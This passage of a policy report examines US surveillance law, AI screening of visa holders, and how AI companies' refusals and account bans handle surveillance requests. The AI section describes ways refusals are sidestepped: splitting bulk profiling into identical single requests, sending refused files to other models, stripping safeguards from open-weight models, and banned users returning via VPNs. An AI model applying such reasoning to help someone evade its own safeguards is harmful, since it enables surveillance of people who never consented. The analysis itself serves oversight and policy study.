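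If the law leaves a gap, a company's refusal may not fill it. Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead* quotes an account that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but resisted the bulk analysis of Americans' commercial data. The campaign group objects that such material surely includes the Section 702 database, which contains Americans' messages. The objection is sound, but Anthropic's distinction still has some logic, because Section 702 data is subject to query rules, audits and court oversight, and purchased data mostly is not. The value of the distinction depends on whether those rules apply to what the model does.

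### A lapsed law and continuing collection

Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026. That month, lawmakers from both parties who wanted changes forced a short extension. According to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), they were holding out for at least a rule that the FBI get a warrant based on probable cause before reading Americans' information. The law lapsed on 12 June after lawmakers from both parties opposed another temporary extension, as the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported. It was the first lapse since Congress created the programme in 2008.

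Lawmakers had long warned about the danger of letting the law expire, although CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) noted a debate over what a lapse would mean. The lapse has so far had little effect on collection. The FISA Court approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, and American companies must still hand over data until that approval expires in March 2027. ARI said in August that "the sky has not yet fallen", and argued that Congress could now consider reforms without the pressure of a deadline.

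The deadline is approaching again. In November the heads of the Justice Department, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked Congress to revive and extend the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, want to renew it before the new Congress takes office, Sledge reports. One route is to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Baratta objects in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme if given the chance. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill, and an account from 4 December mentions no later decision.

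Collection will stop in March if Congress waits too long, which is a fair argument for a quick renewal. But if Congress renewed the programme in December, most of the public, and anyone advising them, would have to judge it without the court's latest opinion on how agencies search its data. A December renewal would also remove the pressure to publish that opinion before the vote.

The proposed warrant requirement, the reform that the programme's critics want most, would apply to queries for US persons, so its reach depends on what counts as such a query. If a summary of a foreigner's contacts is not a query for the Americans in it, an analyst could still read the paragraph on Pruitt without a warrant. Congress could fix this by defining a query to include any output that identifies a US person. That would be a large change, because a single summary could then require several warrants.

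Letting the programme end would not settle the question soon either. Under the rules the court approved in 2025, the FBI may generally keep unreviewed raw messages for five years after the relevant certification expires. If those rules stay in place, the bureau could still be searching messages from the current certification in early 2032.

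## Purchased data and AI screening of visa holders

The FISA Court reviews the rules for searching intercepted messages, but no court routinely reviews how agencies search the records they buy. Those records can include phone locations, and a month of them could reveal more about a person than some of their emails would.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

Since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, a federal agency generally needs a warrant to make a company hand over a person's phone location records. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 also forbids phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. But the act does not cover data brokers, which barely existed in 1986. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that a company barred from selling records to an agency can sell them to a broker, which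 can then sell them to the agency.

The agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits what the government can compel, and that brokers sell voluntarily. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data. Officials add that the government is one of many customers. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) lists businesses, charities and foreign adversaries among the other buyers.

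That is a fair argument for buying a newspaper archive but a weaker one for buying location data, because a shop that buys Pruitt's movements can only send her advertisements, while the government can stop her at an airport. ODNI's definition of commercial data weakens the argument further, because it includes data that companies supply for the government's exclusive use, which no ordinary customer could buy. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

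### The intelligence agencies' own rules

In June 2023 ODNI released a partly declassified report on these purchases, written by a panel of senior advisers. Senator Ron Wyden and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had pressed for its release. EPIC's Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, summarised the main finding, which was that the agencies were acquiring more and more commercial data, including locations, but did not know how much they had, what kinds, or what they were doing with it.

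The panel also warned that such data could expose people's private behaviour, social connections and speech, according to CBS News' *U.S. intelligence acquires "significant amount" of Americans' personal data*. The poor record-keeping is arguably more serious, because an agency can't enforce rules on using data it doesn't know it has.

ODNI responded with a policy framework in May 2024 and replaced it with a signed policy later that year. Its *Commercially Available Information Statement* (2024) accepts that records that seem harmless separately can raise serious privacy concerns when agencies combine them using better analytic tools. This reasoning is close to the mosaic theory, but ODNI adopted it as policy, not constitutional law.

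The policy's stricter rules apply to "sensitive" commercial data. A purchased dataset is sensitive if it contains a substantial volume of identifiable information about US persons, or more than a trivial amount about matters such as their politics, religion, health or finances, or about activities that reveal their pattern of life over time. A file of phone locations from Ohio would almost certainly qualify.

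Before buying such a file, an agency must identify a need for it, confirm its legal authority, try to trace where the data came from, and judge whether the value probably outweighs the risks. The agency's head or a senior delegate must approve the purchase in writing. In an emergency, the agency can buy first and do this work promptly afterwards.

The rules on searching the file are looser. If an agency decides that it needs extra safeguards, it must adopt at least one, and the policy lists examples. One example is requiring a written justification and a senior leader's approval before any search that is meant to return a known US person's information, or is reasonably likely to return a lot of information about US persons. This safeguard would cover a model reading a million files, even if nobody searched for a name.

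Having staff give written reasons and get approval before each search would be one of the better use rules for bulk analysis if it were compulsory. Otherwise, an agency could restrict access to a small team, or train its staff more, and let them search without asking anyone. The FBI's experience with Section 702 suggests that written reasons and prior approval are the safeguards most worth having, but an agency in a hurry would be most tempted to leave them out.

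The policy appears to remain in force, but its future is uncertain. In March 2026 ODNI's *Policies* page said that intelligence policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction", though ODNI still listed the policy in July. The tracking page *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026) records an amendment from February 2025. As of September 2026, it had not verified that ODNI had delivered the reports the policy requires, including a public one every two years.

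### What the FBI and immigration agencies buy

On 18 March 2026 Wyden asked FBI director Kash Patel whether he would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit, and answered that the bureau "uses all tools" and buys commercial information in ways that comply with the Constitution and the 1986 act, FedScoop (2026) reported. He may well be right about the act, since it doesn't cover brokers.

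The Washington Times (2026) took Patel's answer as confirmation that the FBI buys location data gathered through online advertising, which would reverse what his predecessor, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023. That is the natural reading given the question, but the words FedScoop quotes refer only to commercial information in general. Patel added that the purchases had produced "valuable intelligence". Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, argued that the danger of the government abusing purchased data, once theoretical, now felt more immediate.

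Immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access* lists a $22.8 million contract for CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, expanded agreements with the data broker LexisNexis, and purchases of real-time phone tracking through firms such as Pen-Link. In February 2026 the Border Patrol also gained access to Clearview AI's database of more than 60 billion images copied from the internet. ODNI's policy covers only intelligence agencies, so it does not bind Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or the Border Patrol.

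The Pentagon's wish to analyse commercial data was part of its dispute with Anthropic. Axios reported that Amodei argued that where such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI.

### Two bills to close the gap

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban many of these purchases. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, as POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole* notes, but it did not become law. Its sponsors have now included it in a much larger bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which would also renew Section 702 until April 2030. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced that bill in the Senate on 12 March (Wyden, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

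The purchase ban would prohibit federal law enforcement agencies from paying for personal data about US persons, or about anyone reasonably believed to be in the United States when the data was created. A foreign student in Ohio would therefore have the same protection as Pruitt. The FBI could not obtain data that another agency or a local police force had bought, or use such data as evidence. State and local police could still buy data, but would have to publish yearly figures on their spending and the number of people affected.

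The exceptions include payments to whistleblowers and background checks done with the person's written consent. An agency could also buy a large foreign dataset that included some Americans if it had no reasonable way to exclude them, but it would have to design its searches to avoid them and destroy any of their data that the searches returned.

A separate part of the bill covers intelligence agencies. Rep. Lofgren's office says the bill as a whole would ban the federal government from buying Americans' data from brokers.

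The bill would also restrict searches of personal data for "particular" people, usually by requiring a court order that would let the agency demand the records. This restriction might not cover using a model to flag anyone suspicious, because that is not a search for a particular person. The purchase ban would matter more, because it would remove most of the model's data.

For Section 702, the bill would generally require a warrant or a FISA Court order before anyone read the results of a search for a US person. Its definition of a query includes automated searches and retrieval from an existing set of results, so it would clearly cover the FBI's participants filter. It would also cover a search that named nobody if a significant purpose was to find an American's information, such as a request for "the Ohio furniture importer". Whether it would cover a summary of all the shipping agent's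 contacts is arguable, since the analyst could say that he was interested only in the agent.

Another provision would require the FISA Court to appoint an outside privacy expert when the government sought approval for a new technology or a new use of an existing one. The court could decline only if it found in writing that the request raised no such issue. The expert could then ask what an AI tool does before the court approved it.

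ODNI defends buying data on the grounds that the data often has "critical intelligence value" and that existing rules already protect privacy. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, has also defended the FBI's purchases. A ban on federal purchases would put American investigators at some disadvantage, since foreign governments could keep buying the same files. But that disadvantage is a better argument for regulating the brokers than for leaving federal purchases alone.

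Opponents of the warrant rule say it would slow urgent investigations. ARI replies that the bill has an exception for emergencies, and that the government would likely have probable cause whenever it had adequate reason to suspect an American. The second point is too optimistic, because agents often search to learn whether somebody deserves suspicion. The agent in Cleveland would struggle to get a warrant for Pruitt based on a tip and some emails about a container, so the bill would stop some searches like his.

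How much the government would lose is unclear. ARI cites PCLOB's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown searches for Americans to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. The bill also allows searches with the person's consent and for defence against cyberattacks, which should preserve many of the FBI's searches to help victims.

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and had not become law by early December. Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

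Even if the bill passed, officials could still read public posts for free, and agencies could buy material that people chose to publish if the sellers swore to where it came from. The State Department's screening of foreign students relies heavily on public posts.

### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 Axios' *Scoop* (2025) revealed the programme, which the department calls "Catch and Revoke". It aims to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other groups the United States designates as terrorist. Officials said AI would help them review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of terrorist sympathies expressed after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023.

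They also planned to search government databases for visa holders with arrests, and to check news reports about demonstrations and lawsuits by Jewish students. To prepare, they had searched the records of 100,000 people in the student visa system for visas that the Biden administration had revoked after an arrest or school suspension. They said they found none.

The review is bulk analysis, like the warehouse search. All of the material was public or already held by the government, so the department did not need a warrant or a broker.

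The government has since widened its vetting. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the department told consular officers on 25 March 2025 to review the social media of all student visa applicants for links to terrorism. The project also records a reported plan to review more than 55 million visas for violations.

The law firm Jackson Lewis' *'Catch and Revoke' Program Takes Off* explains that AI tools flag people for further investigation, so a flag does not itself cancel a visa. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* describes an allegation that a "Tiger Team" of analysts at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then built files on those who had expressed disfavoured views. A 1952 immigration law lets the secretary of state revoke the visas of people he considers a threat.

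Jackson Lewis put revocations at about 300 in the programme's early months. The figure does not show how much the software mattered, because officials might have found some of these visa holders through news reports, lawsuits or arrest records.

Little is publicly known about the screening's mistakes. Abed Ayoub, who heads the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, told Axios that the government was "policing speech and using faulty technology", but the article gives no example of someone wrongly flagged. The same arithmetic applies as with smugglers. If few students support Hamas, even an accurate model could flag mostly people who do not.

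Measuring its accuracy would also require agreement on what it was meant to find. A senior official told Axios that a post could be grounds for revocation if it appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas". EFF, a digital rights group, cites reports of a search for "antisemitic activity" as well. Reviewers might disagree about whether a student who shares casualty figures from Gaza is a correct match, and a model that followed its instructions perfectly could still flag lawful speech.

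### The court challenges

A federal court has considered how officials treated protesters, but not how accurate the software was. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, two academic associations challenged the arrest and deportation of foreign students and faculty. After a trial, Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting people for pro-Palestinian protest in order to chill such speech.

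In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* describes this as an order to stop the arrests and deportations of the associations' members. But Young declined to issue the injunction the associations wanted, and the appeals court suspended a measure that would have helped their members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status.

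The associations are asking the appeals court for an injunction. They argue that the administration denies the policy exists while claiming the power to keep targeting people for the same speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy*. As of late November 2026, the court had not set a date for argument.

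Young's ruling concerned arrests and deportations. Three labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, have sued over the surveillance itself. EFF's *Supplemental Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to monitor the online speech of visa holders and lawful permanent residents for views it dislikes, and that it publicises the threat of immigration enforcement to frighten others into silence.

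In March, Clayton and Jude (2026), representing the government, asked the judge to dismiss the case. In May the unions were still arguing about standing, meaning whether they had suffered enough injury to sue, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2025). In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), however, a challenge to the deportation and visa-revocation laws themselves, the court refused to dismiss the case for lack of standing at the first stage.

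On 14 July 2026, Judge Boasberg, who had ruled against the FBI's searches in 2018, halted a related policy that required consular officers to check visa applicants' résumés and public profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking or research on misinformation. He found that the policy was unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination (*Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work*, 2026).

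These rulings restrict what the government may do to people because of their views. They protect public posts more than the Fourth Amendment does, but usually only after somebody has lost a visa, been arrested or stopped speaking.

### Whose models read the files

Axios' report on Catch and Revoke does not name the AI tools or their suppliers. DHS has disclosed more about its own tools in its published inventory of AI uses. Two ICE entries in the 2025 edition describe generative AI that reads text about people.

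The first handles tips from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes a language model that briefly summarizes each web tip, so an analyst knows roughly what the tip contains before reading it. The tool also helps staff find urgent cases sooner. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* adds that it can translate tips.

The other tool, ELITE, extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. Officers use the addresses to build enforcement leads, and would otherwise have to pick them out of messy documents by hand.

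Federal guidance counts an AI use as "high impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS gave this label to 35 law enforcement uses, but not to tip processing. DHS first presumed that ELITE was high impact, then decided it was not.

These decisions are defensible if an officer checks the original document every time. Without that check, officers could go to a stranger's home because of a wrongly extracted address.

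It is less clear whether language models read social media posts for DHS. Nextgov's list includes "Open Source and Social Media Analysis", but that label covers many kinds of software. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes an ICE plan for continuous monitoring with tools from companies such as ShadowDragon, Clearview AI and Palantir. It also describes a DHS pilot of a generative AI toolkit called LIGER. Neither description shows that a language model judges what people post.

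Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies the technology for both ELITE and tip processing. FedScoop reports that the tip tool runs on "commercially available large language models" not trained on agency data. DHS does not name the models' makers, so the public can't tell which company's usage rules apply or whether those rules allow the work.

The inventory also can't show whether any provider has refused, because it lists the tools DHS uses and would omit a company that turned the department down. A refusal would also be awkward to enforce, because ICE uses the model through Palantir. The model's maker might have to rely on its contract with Palantir, or on the model itself to decline.

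## How trained refusals and account bans handle surveillance requests

A model that an agency reaches through Palantir can decline a request even if its maker never learns who sent it. But the model has far less information than Justice Department auditors have when they review an FBI search. A company that hosts its own model can also find and close suspicious accounts, as OpenAI did several times in 2025 and 2026 when users wanted help monitoring social media.

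### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Its developer then trains it on example conversations, including some in which the right reply is to decline. Next, people or other models score its replies, and the training software adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This training produces a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden requests, so two wordings of the same request can get different answers.

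The developer has to decide which replies deserve a high score. Anthropic relies heavily on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document describing how Claude should behave. It generally favours cultivating good judgement over imposing strict rules, because rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, and it keeps a few for things Claude should never do.

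They also worry that teaching a narrow behaviour can have broad effects. A model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might start protecting itself at the user's expense in other situations. Similarly, a model taught to refuse every summary of somebody's correspondence might become unhelpful with much ordinary office work.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, quotes a passage in which Anthropic compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. The essay treats this as actively encouraging refusal, not just permitting it. Unlike the soldier, who can see the protesters, a model that summarises Joan Pruitt's posts has only some text about armchairs and late containers,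 which may not show what the summary is for.

### What information the model has

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a series of messages, each labeled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the customer who built the application, and user messages usually from the person typing. Tool messages contain material such as search results.

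The labels determine which instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system, developer and user messages. Quoted documents and search results have no authority of their own. If Pruitt added a line to her email signature forbidding AI systems to read her messages, the model should treat it as part of the text and continue with its task.

An agency or its contractor would normally be the developer. It could tell the model that all users are authorised analysts, and the model would usually have no way to check. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model reached through its API, the interface that lets software send requests automatically, cannot determine whether there is a separate user or what that user does with its output.

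A publicist, a recruiter or a biographer might send a model the request "Summarise this woman's public posts since January and list the people she mentions most." An agency examining a million people could send the same request a million times, each time with a different person's posts. Each request would arrive in its own conversation, and the model answering one would have no access to the others.

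The table shows who has which information.

| Information | Model handling one request | Company, if it monitors the account | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of similar requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where the records came from | Only if the request states it | Only if the agency discloses it | Usually |
| What happens to the person afterwards | No | No | Usually |

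A company that monitored the account would almost certainly notice a job of this size. But volume alone does not prove surveillance, because a firm that studies customer reviews for a retailer might send just as much text with equally repetitive instructions. To tell the difference, the company would have to look at the contents or ask the customer. On a classified network, it might not even be able to see how much text the customer sends.

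The mosaic theory deals with a similar problem in law. It holds that surveillance steps that are not searches individually can amount to a search when combined. Chief Judge Sentelle rejected this, reasoning that a sum of zeroes is zero. A model that assesses one request at a time in effect applies his reasoning, because it can't consider what the requests add up to, whereas a judge can look back over a whole investigation.

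Companies could narrow this gap. OpenAI can insert system messages into a conversation, so it could in principle tell the model that an account had sent 40,000 similar requests that day. This would work only where the company could count the requests.

Trained refusals are most likely to work when a customer asks the model to design the whole job. A request for software that will read a million people's files and rank them by suspicion reveals both the scale and the purpose. Once the software exists, a cheaper model can read the files one at a time without being shown either.

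### The companies' published rules

OpenAI says its models should never facilitate harms such as mass surveillance, genocide and terrorism in any deployment. The limit appears in an overview meant mainly for human readers, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

Customers must also obey OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November. They may not monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They also may not classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, or use a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Read literally, these rules prohibit scoring a million people as possible smugglers.

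Government agencies can get different terms. OpenAI must review and approve any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence, and it can exempt a particular partner from some of its bans. The exemption applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions. Prior review is a sensible safeguard because the company can ask how many people the agency will examine and where the records came from, information the model may never receive. But the agency may expand its use after the review, and the company may not find out.

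Approved agencies remain subject to OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, an undated document that rules out mass domestic surveillance. The company's definition includes "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within a government's jurisdiction, inferring people's sensitive traits to disadvantage them, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights.

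This definition is better than the law in one respect, because it covers analysis as well as collection. It would also protect a foreign student in Ohio as much as Pruitt. But the words "unauthorized or unconstrained" are a problem. If a senior official approved the purchase of a location file and restricted access to a small team, as ODNI's policy on commercial data allows, the agency could argue that its analysis was both authorised and constrained, however many people were in the file.

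OpenAI also forbids automated decisions that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest. A model could still rank a million people and pass the top 500 to an analyst, who would make the decision. The company insists that human judgement be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and a review that gives an analyst ten minutes for each name might fail that test. Somebody would have to notice such a failure, however, and OpenAI accepts that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings. It wants government officials to have enough access to oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs and misuse detection where the risk justifies them. These measures resemble the ones that improved the FBI's compliance, but the agency being overseen would have to cooperate.

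Anthropic's usage policy restricts the use of its models for criminal justice, censorship, surveillance and "prohibited law enforcement purposes". Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reported that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy. Their complaints suggest that it hindered some work, but not that anyone abandoned that work. According to the University of Oxford (2026), the Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over its refusal to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance.

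The public documents may not describe the models that agencies use. Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for its general-access models, and they mention that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Their preface does not identify those models, so it is unclear whether a government version would refuse less.

Training a model to be less cautious with violent messages would have a legitimate purpose. A counterterrorism analyst reads threats and descriptions of attacks all day, and a model that declined to process them would be useless for that work. But the same training might also make the model less cautious with requests to profile people. If the model ran only on a government network, independent researchers could not easily check whether this had happened.

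### How often models refuse

When Staab and colleagues asked models to infer personal details from Reddit profiles in 2023, the highest refusal rate was 10.7%. Newer models may behave differently. The researchers were measuring accuracy, so they did not compare requests a model should refuse with similar ones it should accept.

A better test would send a model the same posts with the same instruction and change only the stated purpose. The request would come from a biographer who has the subject's consent in one version, and from an official who wants to punish people for their opinions in another. Refusing the official would count as protection, and refusing the biographer would count as wrongly rejecting legitimate work. The test should also include requests that state no purpose, since requests in a bulk job might well omit it.

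Better training cannot help a model distinguish surveillance requests from honest ones when they state no purpose. If a publicist and an agency send the same words and posts, and the model has no other information, it is equally likely to refuse either. Suppose honest customers send 100 million such requests in a month and an agency sends one million. A model that refused 10.7% of all these requests at random would turn away about 107,000 from the agency and 10.7 million from honest customers.

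The refusals would barely affect the agency, because sending the 107,000 refused files to a different model would cost only about $45,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 42 cents each. Having people read them would cost about $13.4 million, but the agency would have to pay that only if every suitable model refused the same files.

Companies therefore have good reason to keep wrongful refusals rare. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and consider the risk of excessive caution as real as the risk of harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view, but the customers who made the 10.7 million honest requests refused in the example would also have a fair complaint.

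A model could instead ask the user for a reason. Having to write down reasons probably made FBI staff think about the rules before they searched Section 702 data, and an analyst might do the same if a model asked why he wanted a list of Pruitt's contacts. The exchange would also leave a record for an auditor, if the agency kept it. The effect would be much smaller in an automated job, where software could give the same answer a million times.

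### The accounts OpenAI banned

OpenAI's reports on misuse show what happens when users describe a surveillance project fairly openly. The company chose which cases to publish, so the reports don't indicate how common such requests are. Most of the users appeared to be in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes people there getting around the block with VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

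OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) reports that the company banned a group of accounts that probably originated in China. The users had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. They said it searched for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT also proofread claims that the findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, but OpenAI could not verify any of the users' claims.

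One account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The code most often named a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, for analysing posts. OpenAI found no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and could not see whether it ran anywhere else. The ban therefore stopped the operators from using ChatGPT for proofreading and programming, but did not affect the model that would have analysed the posts. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can also remove the models' safeguards.

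A smaller round of bans followed that June. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used its models to analyse datasets and do surveillance-themed research.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two more ambitious projects. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another wanted a proposal for a system to warn of travel by people it classed as high-risk and connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records, the same kind of bulk analysis as the warehouse search.

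OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT refused either request. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not establish whether the Chinese government had used either system. Trained refusals can easily miss office work such as writing a proposal, although both requests stated their purpose.

Other banned users asked about particular critics: one asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers. The model's lack of relevant records was the main thing protecting these people, and an agency that supplied its own records would remove that protection.

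OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which a user asked ChatGPT for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for large-scale analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but left out how to collect it. This looks like a partial refusal, and it fits the idea that models do better when a request reveals the whole design. However, a government that already holds the data may find advice on managing it more useful than advice on collecting it.

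### What happened after a refusal

OpenAI's clearest account of what followed a refusal is about a smear campaign rather than a monitoring tool. In mid-October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. The plan included spreading hostile comments and sending email complaints that appeared to come from foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

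At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report largely followed the rejected plan, and OpenAI's investigators found one of the campaign's hashtags in use from late October. The refusal had delayed the campaign by at most about two weeks. Hardly anyone saw the posts, and the YouTube videos got fewer than ten views each, but there is no sign that ChatGPT's refusal was the reason.

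The same user had ChatGPT edit other reports on efforts to monitor and silence critics of the Chinese government. These reports mentioned using AI for monitoring and profiling, and one claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm the claim. If it is true, the police had alternatives running on their own machines, and losing one ChatGPT account would have made little difference to the monitoring.

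The edited reports gave OpenAI an unusually detailed view of the operation. They mentioned more than 100 tactics and 300 operators in one province, and the company's investigators matched some of the claims to real posts and fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said in an article reposted by the AI Incident Database that users sometimes offer "a glimpse" of their activities elsewhere. According to the article, such efforts will become harder to detect as people do more of the work with tools on their own computers.

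After a ban, the company can no longer see what the user is doing unless they come back, as some do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a repeat offender, probably based in Russia, that ran an influence operation and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Publishing the details of an operation may therefore achieve more than closing its account, because its targets and social media platforms can act on the information.

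The bans were also fairly limited in scope. OpenAI thought the activity it described in October 2025 looked like individuals using ChatGPT, not an institution adopting its models on a large scale. An official who loses access to a chatbot may have to write his own proposals, but his department can still use its databases.

OpenAI gave up little by closing these accounts, because it does not offer its services in China. Refusing a large government customer with an approved contract would be much harder, because the company would have to decide that lawful work counted as mass surveillance and then give up the revenue.

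## Microsoft's withdrawal of services from Israel's Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some of the services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic eavesdropping agency, after journalists reported that the unit was keeping millions of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft had predicted in company documents from 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

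### A million calls an hour

The unit had long intercepted Palestinians' calls, but its own servers could store only the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reports that the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then built the unit a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform. Israeli sources said the project aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

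Sariel's interest began in 2015, when Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings. Many of the attackers were teenagers the security services had never heard of, so a list of suspects was little help. An officer who served under him said Sariel's solution was "tracking everyone, all the time".

According to leaked Microsoft documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on the company's Dutch servers by July 2025. That is equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, which would take 100,000 people a year of full-time listening. But dozens of Israeli units bought Azure services, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the data moved out of the Netherlands after the story broke at up to 8,000 terabytes. With either amount, officers could use most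 calls only by looking up a particular person or relying on software.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped the army plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by picking up plans for attacks. Another officer said that when the army wanted to arrest somebody without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the recordings. An archive of everyone's calls would help both to prevent attacks and to find pretexts for arrests, which is the main reason to want rules on its use.

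### Surveillance under military control

The Israeli army's surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank is subject to Israeli law and the laws of war and occupation, not the Fourth Amendment. The whole population there was the target, whereas Section 702 collects Joan Pruitt's emails only incidentally, and Americans like her get extra protection. In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), several rights groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses and international crimes by Israeli government bodies. The Israeli military says it acts in accordance with international law to counter terrorism.

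A wrong inference can also harm a person more than a long airport interview would, because Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months at a time, without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, doubts that Israeli institutions would restrain the unit. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, and the unit had a strong incentive to watch more people because it had failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. He concludes that companies may be among the few effective checks, though he is uneasy about how well placed they are to judge.

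European law was a more immediate threat to the project because much of the data was in the Netherlands. Unit 8200 went ahead despite a 2022 warning from Israel's Justice Ministry that French and German laws on human rights in companies' supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

### Two reviews

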